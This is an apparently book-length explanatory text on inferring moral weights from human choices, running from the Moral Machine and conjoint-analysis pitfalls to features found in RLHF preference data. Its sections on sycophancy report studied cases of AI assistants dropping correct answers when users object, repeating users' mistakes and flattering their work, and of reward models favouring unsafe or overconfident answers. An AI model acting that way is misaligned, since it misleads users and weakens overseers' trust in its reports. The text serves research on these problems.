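The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016 and asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma the car either stays on course or swerves, and each option kills a different group of one to five characters. The 20 kinds of character include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a criminal and a cat.

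A session has 13 dilemmas: two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives, and one that is completely random. Every dilemma also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, which makes nine factors in all.

The two sides of a dilemma were often closely matched except for the factor being tested. Awad and colleagues paired each female character in a gender dilemma with her male counterpart, such as a female athlete with a male one. In a dilemma about numbers, one side had the same characters as the other plus some extra ones. Only the random dilemma, one in thirteen, could test whether one child should outweigh three adults. The voting system by Noothigattu and colleagues has a feature for each of the 20 kinds of character, plus one for being a passenger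 and one for legality. It can compare one child with three adults by adding up weights, but it learned those weights mostly from dilemmas that tested other comparisons.

Awad and colleagues summarised the decisions with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the others vary as in the experiment. For age it is

AMCE = average chance that the young are spared − average chance that the old are spared

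The difference was 0.49. An age dilemma always sets a younger group against an older one, so the two chances add up to 1 and must be about 75% and 25%. Because the website assigned the features at random, this comparison of averages doesn't depend on the additive assumption behind a logistic weight.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next strongest were for saving pedestrians crossing legally and people of higher status. The preferences for fit people, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course were weaker. A girl on her own was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than an adult man or woman. Criminals ranked just below dogs, and only cats ranked lower.

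Countries fell into three broad groups. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern group that included Japan and Indonesia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a Southern group that included Latin America. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. This is some evidence that the weight on status reflects a real attitude, since a quirk of the website would presumably affect every country alike. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the website may have attracted different kinds of people in each country.

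### When equality is not an option

Every Moral Machine dilemma requires visitors to choose who dies, so someone who thinks a car should ignore gender has no option that expresses that view. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added such an option and found that most people chose it.

Researchers asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time. Some had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. Others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment preferred it. About 80% also chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of lives.

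A logistic model fitted to the forced answers would give being a woman a weight of about 1.96, the natural logarithm of 87.7/12.3. That is close in size to the weight on heavy drinking in the study of eight kidney patients. Yet almost everyone in a comparable group thought the car should give gender no weight. Most people apparently have a slight preference for saving women, which they would rather use only when they have to choose. The forced answers measure this preference accurately as a tie-breaker, but the weight is an artefact of the forced choice if it is read as a policy that people want.

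In a reply printed with the criticism, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not the third. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as one that kills them indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. On half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The wording therefore affects the answers, but it can't fully explain the preference for equality on gender or status.

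Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could ignore it themselves when choosing. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. Their argument holds for people who do ignore a feature, but the 87.7% who saved women show that people can reject a feature as policy and still use it when they have no other basis for choosing.

The stronger part of the reply is new data from Moral Machine visitors, who could set a slider for each of the nine factors after their 13 dilemmas. The midpoint meant treating both sides equally. The 585,531 people who moved at least one slider again showed strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the lawful. Equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying versus swerving, which were also the four weakest effects in the original results.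 The slider results differed from the dilemma results on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equality.

The slider results are not conclusive. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, which would bias the answers towards those choices, and on at least one factor only about a third of visitors moved it. The visitors had also just answered 13 dilemmas about whom to kill. On age, the two methods still give different results, with most people choosing equality in one and favouring the young in the other. On status, even the original team's data show that the weight from forced choices differs from what people say they want. The team calls that weight an implicit bias that users would probably be unhappy to see a car act on.

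In Bigman and Gray's last study, 993 people chose between two policies for a car. One policy used only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first. Because the question grouped age, gender and status together, someone who wanted to favour children but not executives could not express both views.

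### The mix of cases

An AMCE is an average over cases, and researchers decide which cases to include. Suppose people save a child over an adult by a margin of 0.6 when the child is crossing legally and by 0.2 when the child is crossing illegally. If half the dilemmas are of each kind, the AMCE for being a child is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

If nine in ten children cross legally, it is 0.56. No one's judgments have changed, and each number is a correct average over its own set of cases.

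De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai studied this problem in political science in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*. Conjoint experiments, like the Moral Machine, ask people to choose between profiles with randomly assigned attributes. Nearly nine in ten conjoint experiments published in major political science journals between 2014 and 2018 made every value of an attribute equally likely, which is true of few real populations.

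Ono and Burden ran an experiment to test whether voters discriminate against women. Each of the 1,583 participants judged ten pairs of invented candidates with 13 randomly assigned attributes. Being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, a negligible effect. But two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or favoured abortion rights. Among 296 actual Republican legislators, one favoured abortion rights and two were neutral.

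De la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the invented candidates resembled real members of Congress. Women then had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats, which the original average had hidden. For presidential candidates, reweighting made little difference because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

The mix matters only if the effect of a feature varies from case to case and the cases in the experiment differ from the ones of interest. In the example of the child crossing the road, the effect varies by 0.4 (from 0.2 to 0.6) and the share of legal crossings differs by 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.9). The product of these two differences is 0.16, which equals the gap between the two AMCEs.

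A feature's average marginal component effect (AMCE) can vary between datasets even when people's weights don't, because a logistic weight changes the choice probability more when the options are closely matched. A weight of 0.7 gives a feature an AMCE of about 0.17 in a dataset full of 50–50 cases, and about 0.02 in one where the chance of choosing the option is already 95%. The logistic weight would be 0.7 in both datasets if the additive model is right; otherwise, it would also depend on the mix of cases.

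Reweighting requires a target distribution, which is easier to find for politicians than for car crashes. Awad and colleagues say that the frequency of real crash dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate. Without that information, a researcher can recalculate the weights for several plausible mixes of dilemmas and report how much they change. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend the same approach for experiments about policies that have no real counterpart.

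The weight of a feature also depends on which of its values are compared. The website had three levels of what its designers called social value, with homeless people and criminals at the bottom and doctors, executives and pregnant women at the top. For the published result on status, they compared only homeless people with executives. The result is an average for that one contrast, so it should not be applied to a clerk and a manager.

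### A strong minority and a weak majority

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that a feature can have a positive AMCE even when most people prefer the opposite and every participant chooses rationally.

Suppose ten people answer a set of questions, each a choice between a young kidney patient and an old one. Each patient's waiting time is randomly set to short or long. Six people care mainly about waiting time and favour the older patient when both have waited equally long. The other four always choose the younger patient.

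| Waiting time | Share of questions | The six choose | The four choose | Share of answers for the young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young patient has waited longer | 25% | Young | Young | 100% |
| Equal | 50% | Old | Young | 40% |
| Old patient has waited longer | 25% | Old | Young | 40% |

Overall, 55% of the answers favour the young patient and 45% the old one, which gives youth an AMCE of +0.10. Yet six of the ten people would give the kidney to the older patient if all else were equal. Their preference affects the AMCE less because they often choose by waiting time instead, while the other four answer every question by age.

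If all the patients had waited equally long, only 40% of the answers would favour the young, and the AMCE would be −0.20. The AMCE's sign therefore depends on how often the researchers let waiting time differ between patients.

The AMCE still correctly measures how much a feature changes an option's average share of the choices, and a measure that takes account of how strongly people feel can be more useful than a headcount. If nine people in ten slightly prefer left-handed patients but never let it affect a real decision, a value near zero seems right. But it is a mistake to report the AMCE as what most people want. For example, gender had one of the smallest effects in the Moral Machine's full dilemmas, where much else varies, but Bigman and Gray found that seven in eight people save women when gender is all they have to go on.

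### Who answered

Visitors to the Moral Machine were self-selected, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Only 27% of those who gave usable demographic information were women. Awad and colleagues say their sample is arguably close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" interested in driverless cars, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word.

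Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more influence to under-represented groups, a method called post-stratification. Suppose women spare female characters by a margin of 0.20 and men by 0.10. A sample with 27% women would give an average margin of 0.127, and weighting men and women equally would raise it to 0.15. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census data on gender, age, income and education. The order and direction of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians.

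They also split the respondents in two by each of six traits: age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Both halves always leaned the same way on all nine factors, so a sample with more women or more religious people would probably have changed the size of the weights but not their sign. However, reweighting only corrects for traits that the survey recorded. If people who enjoy an online game about fatal crashes think differently about them from people of the same age, gender and education who don't, reweighting the sample to match a census won't correct for that difference.

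The worldwide figures also depend on where the respondents lived. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Pooling the answers gives the most represented of these countries thousands of times more influence than the least represented, a difference that has little to do with their populations.

### Dilemmas as a standard

Even a perfect survey of moral choices would not establish which choices are right. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that researchers misuse dilemmas when they treat the answers as a standard for machines to meet. Philosophers invented trolley problems to find out which features of a case matter. Someone who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man off a bridge to stop it, has learned that something other than the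 number of deaths affects their judgement. The next step is to work out what that is and whether it should affect their judgement. A table of how many people pull the lever doesn't settle either question, so matching the table doesn't show that a self-driving car acts ethically.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related objection to the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues. Aggregated preferences are still facts about people, and it is doubtful that any method of adding them up can turn them into a justification. People may also choose for reasons unrelated to overall benefit, which weakens the defense that the most popular choice is ethical because it produces the most benefit. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves claim only that their system makes credible decisions.

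Both objections apply more to later uses of the Moral Machine than to the original study. Iyad Rahwan, one of its designers, told MIT News that the team wanted to involve the public in the discussion and learn which factors people think are important. The 2018 article notes that German guidelines prohibit distinctions based on age, and says that policymakers needn't follow the public's preference for saving children but should be ready to explain why if they don't.

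Other researchers have since used the human AMCEs as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scores language models by how far their nine AMCEs are from the human ones. This scoring counts the effect of forced choice as part of human morality. A language model that gave no priority to executives over homeless people would lose points, although visitors who adjusted the slider for status most often chose equality.

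LaCroix still sees some use for dilemmas, because they can help reveal which features a system responds to. A developer who discovers that a car responds to social status has learned something useful, regardless of public opinion.

### When the features are words

The Moral Machine's features are visible, but a model trained on written cases has to learn its own, and it may learn features of the wording rather than the situation described. Two early projects show how this can happen, though the language models they used are now long out of date.

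The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021), has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. The everyday cases include short scenarios written by crowd workers and longer posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers kept cases on which people clearly agreed. This filtering gives cleaner labels but removes the hard cases, where people's priorities are most likely to conflict.

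The researchers also built a harder test set from examples that other models tended to get wrong. On the everyday cases, the language model RoBERTa-large was right 90% of the time on the ordinary test and 63% on the hard one. A much cruder program, which averaged the meanings of the individual words and ignored their order, scored 63% and 44%, where guessing would score 50%. The cruder program must have learned to associate certain words with wrongdoing, and those associations misled it on the hard cases. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers chose the hard cases for their difficulty. But the cruder program's 63% on the ordinary test shows that vocabulary alone carries some information about the verdicts.

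Delphi, from Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), learned from 1.7 million moral judgements, including some from ETHICS. People who checked its verdicts accepted about 92% of them, but the public easily found weaknesses once they could type in anything. Early users reported that Delphi rated genocide acceptable if the question added that it would make everybody happy. Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist, told *The New York Times* that Delphi rated killing one person acceptable to save 100 others but not to save 101.

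No plausible moral priority makes 101 lives worth less than 100, so Delphi's verdict must have depended on something about the text. A cheerful phrase like "makes everybody happy" had probably appeared mostly in harmless cases in the training data. Test accuracy did little to reveal such errors, because the test questions came from the same sources as the training data and seldom combined an atrocity with a cheerful phrase.

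The annotators also shaped Delphi's verdicts. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality. Its answers were somewhat inconsistent, but they tended to match the principles of the demographic groups that had labelled its data. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected that an average of crowd workers' opinions becomes advice once a system presents it as the answer to an ethical question. A 2025 article by Delphi's developers acknowledges that it has limited cultural awareness and describes it as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, which is a much narrower claim than learning morality. Matching the annotators is a success if Delphi is meant to predict their views, but an artefact of who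 was recruited if it is meant to represent human morality.

### Reading off what a text classifier learned

*What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to make such hidden features visible. It uses about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled with moral categories such as care, harm, authority and subversion. The tweets cover seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter and a hurricane.

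The Tomea method compares classifiers trained on different topics. For each classifier, it uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word moves the prediction towards each moral category, such as subversion or care. The scored words form a kind of dictionary for that classifier. Tomea then measures the distance between two topics' dictionaries, for one category or for all categories together.

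For example, words such as "overthrow" and "mayhem" indicated subversion in the classifier trained on All Lives Matter tweets, while "encourage" and "defiance" indicated it in the one trained on Black Lives Matter tweets. The first set of words describes disorder, and the second describes resistance that the writer may well admire. A developer who trained a classifier on one topic and used it on the other would unknowingly apply a different idea of subversion.

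Tomea doesn't by itself separate artefacts of the dataset from annotators' values. A high score for "mayhem" could mean that annotators regard disorder as subversive, or that the word was common in tweets about one protest. Scores for single words also don't capture the effect of word combinations, such as a negation that reverses the meaning of a sentence. But researchers can use the dictionaries to choose which words to test, for instance by replacing "mayhem" with a neutral word and asking people whether their judgement changes.

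### Right choices, wrong feature

Researchers who train machines on people's preferences use the term "causal confusion" for a model's reliance on a proxy feature. A proxy may be good enough for prediction, but it causes problems when a system uses the model to make decisions.

Tien, He and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their tasks included having a simulated robot feed a person or scratch an itch. The researchers wrote the true goal of each task and used it to generate preferences between pairs of the robot's attempts. They trained a model on these preferences to score any behaviour, then trained a robot to maximise that score. Finally, they compared the robot's score with how well it had met the true goal.

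The learned scores predicted held-out preferences with very little error, yet robots trained on them often did badly on the true goal despite scoring high on the learned one. The problem became worse when the data included irrelevant features that correlated with success, when some preferences were mistaken, or when the model's inputs left out something that mattered.

Suppose people care only about years of life gained when allocating kidneys, but a model puts all its weight on youth, as the lasso can when the two are closely correlated. A hospital then uses the model to find the highest-scoring patient among thousands, and the model picks a 19-year-old whose other illnesses leave her little to gain. Such patients were too rare in the data to affect the accuracy test. A search for the highest score is much more likely to find them because it selects extreme cases, not the typical patients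 on which the model was right.

### What more data can and cannot remove

The Moral Machine's estimate of 0.49 for age has a standard error of 0.0008, so chance is very unlikely to have moved it by more than 0.002. Collecting a hundred times as many answers would reduce the standard error to 0.00008, but if the true figure for the general public were 0.40, the larger survey would still give about 0.49.

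More data does not remove some errors that look like noise. If a fifth of visitors click at random, a true margin of 0.50 is measured as 0.40, however many people take part. The Moral Machine's small icons may have had a similar effect. Visitors who opened the optional text descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, perhaps because those relying on the pictures sometimes mistook one character for another. But people who read descriptions may also be more careful in general.

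| Source of distortion | Effect of more answers of the same kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance patterns in a small sample | Removes it | More answers |
| Random clicking or misread cases | Leaves the weights too small | Clearer cases, attention checks |
| No option to treat people equally | None | Adding the option |
| Unrepresentative mix of cases | None | Reweighting the cases or adding new ones |
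| Self-selected participants | None | Reweighting, or recruiting other people |
| Two features that nearly always occur together | Reduces it slowly | Cases that separate them |
| Two features that always occur together | None | Cases that separate them |
| Words that happen to accompany a verdict | None, unless new texts break the link | Rewriting cases with the words changed |

A very large dataset makes some of these corrections easier. If one dilemma in a thousand has a particular combination of features, 40 million answers include about 40,000 on that combination, while a laboratory study's 2,000 answers would include about two. With 40,000 answers, the combination's effect can be estimated separately and given the share it would have in a realistic mix of dilemmas. But reweighting can't supply answers that were never collected, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas gave visitors no way to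 say that gender shouldn't count.

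## Features and weights found in language-model preference data

Developers of AI assistants also learn weights from pairwise comparisons, but the options are pieces of writing instead of patients or pedestrians, and nobody lists their features in advance. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a language model altered to give each answer a single score. The training usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the answers' scores in place of the kidney patients' totals.

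The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model gives weight to honesty, harm, refusal or flattery, this can affect how the assistant treats everyone who uses it. Some developers use language models to simulate human raters (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026).

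A typical reward model uses a network to turn the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, as it was for the kidney patients, but the numbers aren't labeled. To find out how much honesty counts, researchers look for named features that predict the same choices.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether human choices reward sycophancy, which they define as seeking people's approval in unwanted ways. For example, a sycophantic assistant might drop a correct answer because the user doubts it.

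Researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between answers. Claude 2 suggested features, and the researchers merged similar ones to leave 24, such as truthful, polite, authoritative, and agreeing with what the user stated or implied. GPT-4 then compared the answers on each feature, giving 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were similar. These labels don't record the size of the difference, so a small inaccuracy counts the same as a flagrant lie. A logistic regression predicted the human choices from the labels.

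The regression was Bayesian, so it combined the data with a prior assumption, in this case that most weights are close to zero. This prior shrinks the weights much as the lasso does, and it shrinks those of rare features more. If the features were uncorrelated, it would reduce the weight of a feature that differs in every pair by roughly 0.03, and the weight of one that differs in a fifth of the pairs by roughly 0.13. A reduction of 0.13 is large in this dataset, where no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Going from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of only 0.24.

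The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user remained among the most predictive features when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though authoritativeness was sometimes more predictive. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. The list of features didn't include harm or refusal, so the regression has no weight for either.

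Part of the weight on agreeing with the user may come from ordinary helpfulness, which raters would happily endorse, rather than from a liking for flattery. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a meatless recipe agrees with the preference of someone who asks for a vegetarian one. Separate labels for following a request and for endorsing a false belief would show how much of the weight comes from helpfulness.

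The labels also depend on which language model supplies them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies the questions that AI models prefer to answer, found that feature scores based on a model's own labels correlated at only 0.64 with scores based on consensus labels. Sharma and colleagues checked some of GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with labels from Claude 2, which supports their general pattern more than their exact ranking.

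### Liking flattery or missing the error

Raters can reward a true answer only if they recognise that it is true. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions, such as that vaccines are dangerous or that the sun is yellow when seen from space. Crowd workers, without internet access or any other way to check facts, chose between an answer that corrected the misconception with an explanation and one that persuasively agreed with it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

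These crowd workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so an answer that agreed with the user didn't flatter them. When they chose such an answer, it was most likely because it convinced them. If so, the choice was a mistake by their own standards, and they would reject it if they learned the facts. In ordinary preference data, the rater has often written the prompt, and so may also favor an answer because they enjoy being agreed with. We can't tell from the 15,000 choices how much of the effect comes from raters being convinced and how much from their being flattered.

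The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, partly because it favored fuller answers and the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer from many makes these errors matter more. The researchers generated 4,096 answers to each prompt from a model told to be sycophantic, and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers higher would have reduced this to about 25%, so the 4,096 answers usually included a truthful one.

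Training Claude 2 against the reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not all. During reinforcement learning, the assistant increasingly praised work that the user liked and repeated users' mistakes. However, using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers made the assistant repeat mistakes less often. This fits the regression, in which truthfulness and agreement with the user both had positive weights.

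Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so preference data can't be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models, from the first stage of training to release. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but it appeared in every version with later training. Later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that raters' choices caused this behavior. The study also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

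*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) goes further and divides sycophancy into three modes. A classifier given only the models' answers identified the mode only 57.8% of the time, although the modes were perfectly separable in the models' internal activations. A single weight on agreement might therefore encourage several different behaviours. This is a problem for removing sycophancy from a model, but it matters less for interpreting the choices of raters, who, like the classifier, see only the text.

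In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. To check whether the weight on agreement matches raters' priorities, researchers could show raters the pairs in which they chose the more agreeable answer, tell them which answer was true, and ask whether they stand by their choice.

### Discovering features without a list

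Sharma and colleagues could find a weight only for features they had thought to label. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features in the answers themselves. It has three steps:

1. An existing program turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active in any one pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.
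2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "refuses user's request". Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how the feature affects people's choices, controlling for the difference in length between the answers.

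On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed the test in the second step. Four active features per pair achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, raters had explained some of their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method can miss honesty almost entirely, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The autoencoder can detect a confident tone but probably not a false statement. Partly for this reason, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

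A dataset also can't reveal a preference about a feature that never differs between the two answers, just as the kidney studies couldn't estimate a weight for need. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, which differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers expressing diverse values, which differed more in content. Raters with identical values would therefore have produced different lists of weights in the two projects.

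The table lists some of the morally relevant features. For each one, it shows the change in an answer's predicted chance of being chosen when it has more of the feature than its rival, compared with when the rival has more.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
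| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Each regression includes only one feature and the length of the answers, so the estimate for a feature also includes the effect of anything else that tends to accompany it. Sharma and colleagues instead fitted all their features together.

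### Refusals and unsafe answers

LMArena is a website where visitors type any prompt and vote between answers from two language models. An answer that refused had roughly a 35% chance of winning. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, raters instead preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests.

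The two datasets pose different tasks, so the opposite signs don't show that the two groups have opposite values. In about half of HH-RLHF, the prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers and the labels mark the less harmful answer as better, so a weight against harm in that half partly reflects the task. On LMArena, people vote on answers to their own requests, and someone who asks for toxic content presumably wants it.

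The weight on LMArena therefore looks like a real preference, but one held by visitors who chose to make such requests. The people an unsafe answer might harm have no vote. The votes also don't show what policy the visitors would want. Someone might enjoy getting an answer to a prohibited question and still think a public assistant should refuse it, much as people in the driverless-car surveys saved women when forced to choose but wanted cars to ignore gender.

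The average also mixes different kinds of refusal. The feature was active in 16% of pairs, but a language model that Movva and colleagues used to look for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. Some of the remaining cases may be evasive answers to harmless questions, which people have good reason to dislike.

Movva and colleagues also tested what happens if developers reverse some of the votes. They first trained a small reward model on the original LMArena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It answered only 8.9% of the safety questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the benchmark.

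This is strong evidence that the feature identifies the votes that made the reward model unsafe. The new labels are probably further from what the voters wanted, so the case for swapping them rests on a separate judgement that assistants shouldn't produce such content. Swapping the labels also changes which models look best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the LMArena ratings with swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 language models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

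### Weights that come from the available answers

The largest effect in the table, the 34-point penalty for emphasising sustainability, is probably an artefact. Three quarters of the raters in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A model asked for four answers with diverse values may well give one of them an environmental theme whatever the question, and raters then reject that answer as irrelevant.

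A reward model trained on these choices could penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it, which would be a case of causal confusion. The remedy is to collect pairs in which the topic is relevant and check whether the penalty disappears.

The weight against uncertainty in HH-RLHF is more troubling, because it concerns honesty. The feature covers both honest admissions of not knowing and evasive answers, and raters have good reason to dislike the evasive ones. If most of the uncertain answers they saw were evasive, the reward model could learn to penalise an honest "I don't know" as well. Movva and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training on this dataset makes language models overconfident. Few raters would defend a general rule that an assistant should sound sure when it isn't, so this weight is partly an artefact, and raters would probably disown any part that isn't.

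### Preferences written as principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarises preference data in sentences instead of numbers. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

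The program shows a language model one pair of answers at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and prompts it for principles that could explain the choice. It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each principle to every pair and labels which answer the principle favours, or labels the principle as not relevant. The program ranks the principles by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly.

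This ranking favours principles that apply often. In data from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), "select the response that is overly lengthy" applied to 97% of pairs and matched 57% of the choices in them, so per 100 pairs it matched about 14 more choices than it contradicted. A principle against vague answers would match 73% of the choices where it applied, but it would apply to only 10% of pairs, and the same difference would be less than 5. By default, the program also discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of pairs. Two of the features in the previous table, on sexual roleplay and violent requests, appeared in 9%. Movva and colleagues report that this method missed the unsafe preferences on LMArena, and favouring frequent principles may be one reason.

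Findeis and colleagues looked for biases by testing some principles on three datasets without applying the cutoff. The table shows how often each principle matched people's choices and, in brackets, the share of pairs to which it applied.

| Select the answer that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
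| presents a one-sided argument | 32% (4%) | 53% (5%) | 46% (20%) |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |
| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |

People disfavored vague answers in all three datasets, but they favored neutral answers in PRISM and disfavored them in Chatbot Arena. PRISM's raters were discussing subjects such as abortion and religion, on which many people want an assistant to be balanced. Neutrality is less useful in an answer to a practical question. The weight on neutrality could therefore have opposite signs in the two datasets because their mixes of prompts differ, even if both groups of raters wanted the same thing.

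The principle on neutrality also seems to conflict with the finding by Movva and colleagues that PRISM's raters disliked it when the assistant wouldn't give an opinion, but the two may be compatible. Movva and colleagues also found that raters preferred a neutral tone and disliked definite opinions, so perhaps they wanted a balanced discussion and objected only when the assistant declined to take part. A short phrase like "emphasises neutrality" can describe either a balanced discussion or a refusal to take part, and a language model has to choose between these readings.

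The principles do carry information. When the researchers reversed every human choice in a sample from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, on pairs the program hadn't seen. The constitution didn't improve GPT-4o's accuracy on the original choices, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them. The test is therefore least informative about the common preferences that developers most want to explain. Findeis and colleagues warn that very different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and that the raters may not have used a principle that fits their choices.

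### Weights that change with the prompt

All these methods look for weights after people have made their choices. A reward model can instead have named features built in. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Ratings keep information that a pairwise choice loses, since a choice between answers rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a choice between answers rated 2 and 3.

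A second, smaller network, called a gate, reads the prompt and sets a weight for each objective. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The answer's score is

R = Σ g_i(prompt) × r_i(prompt, answer)

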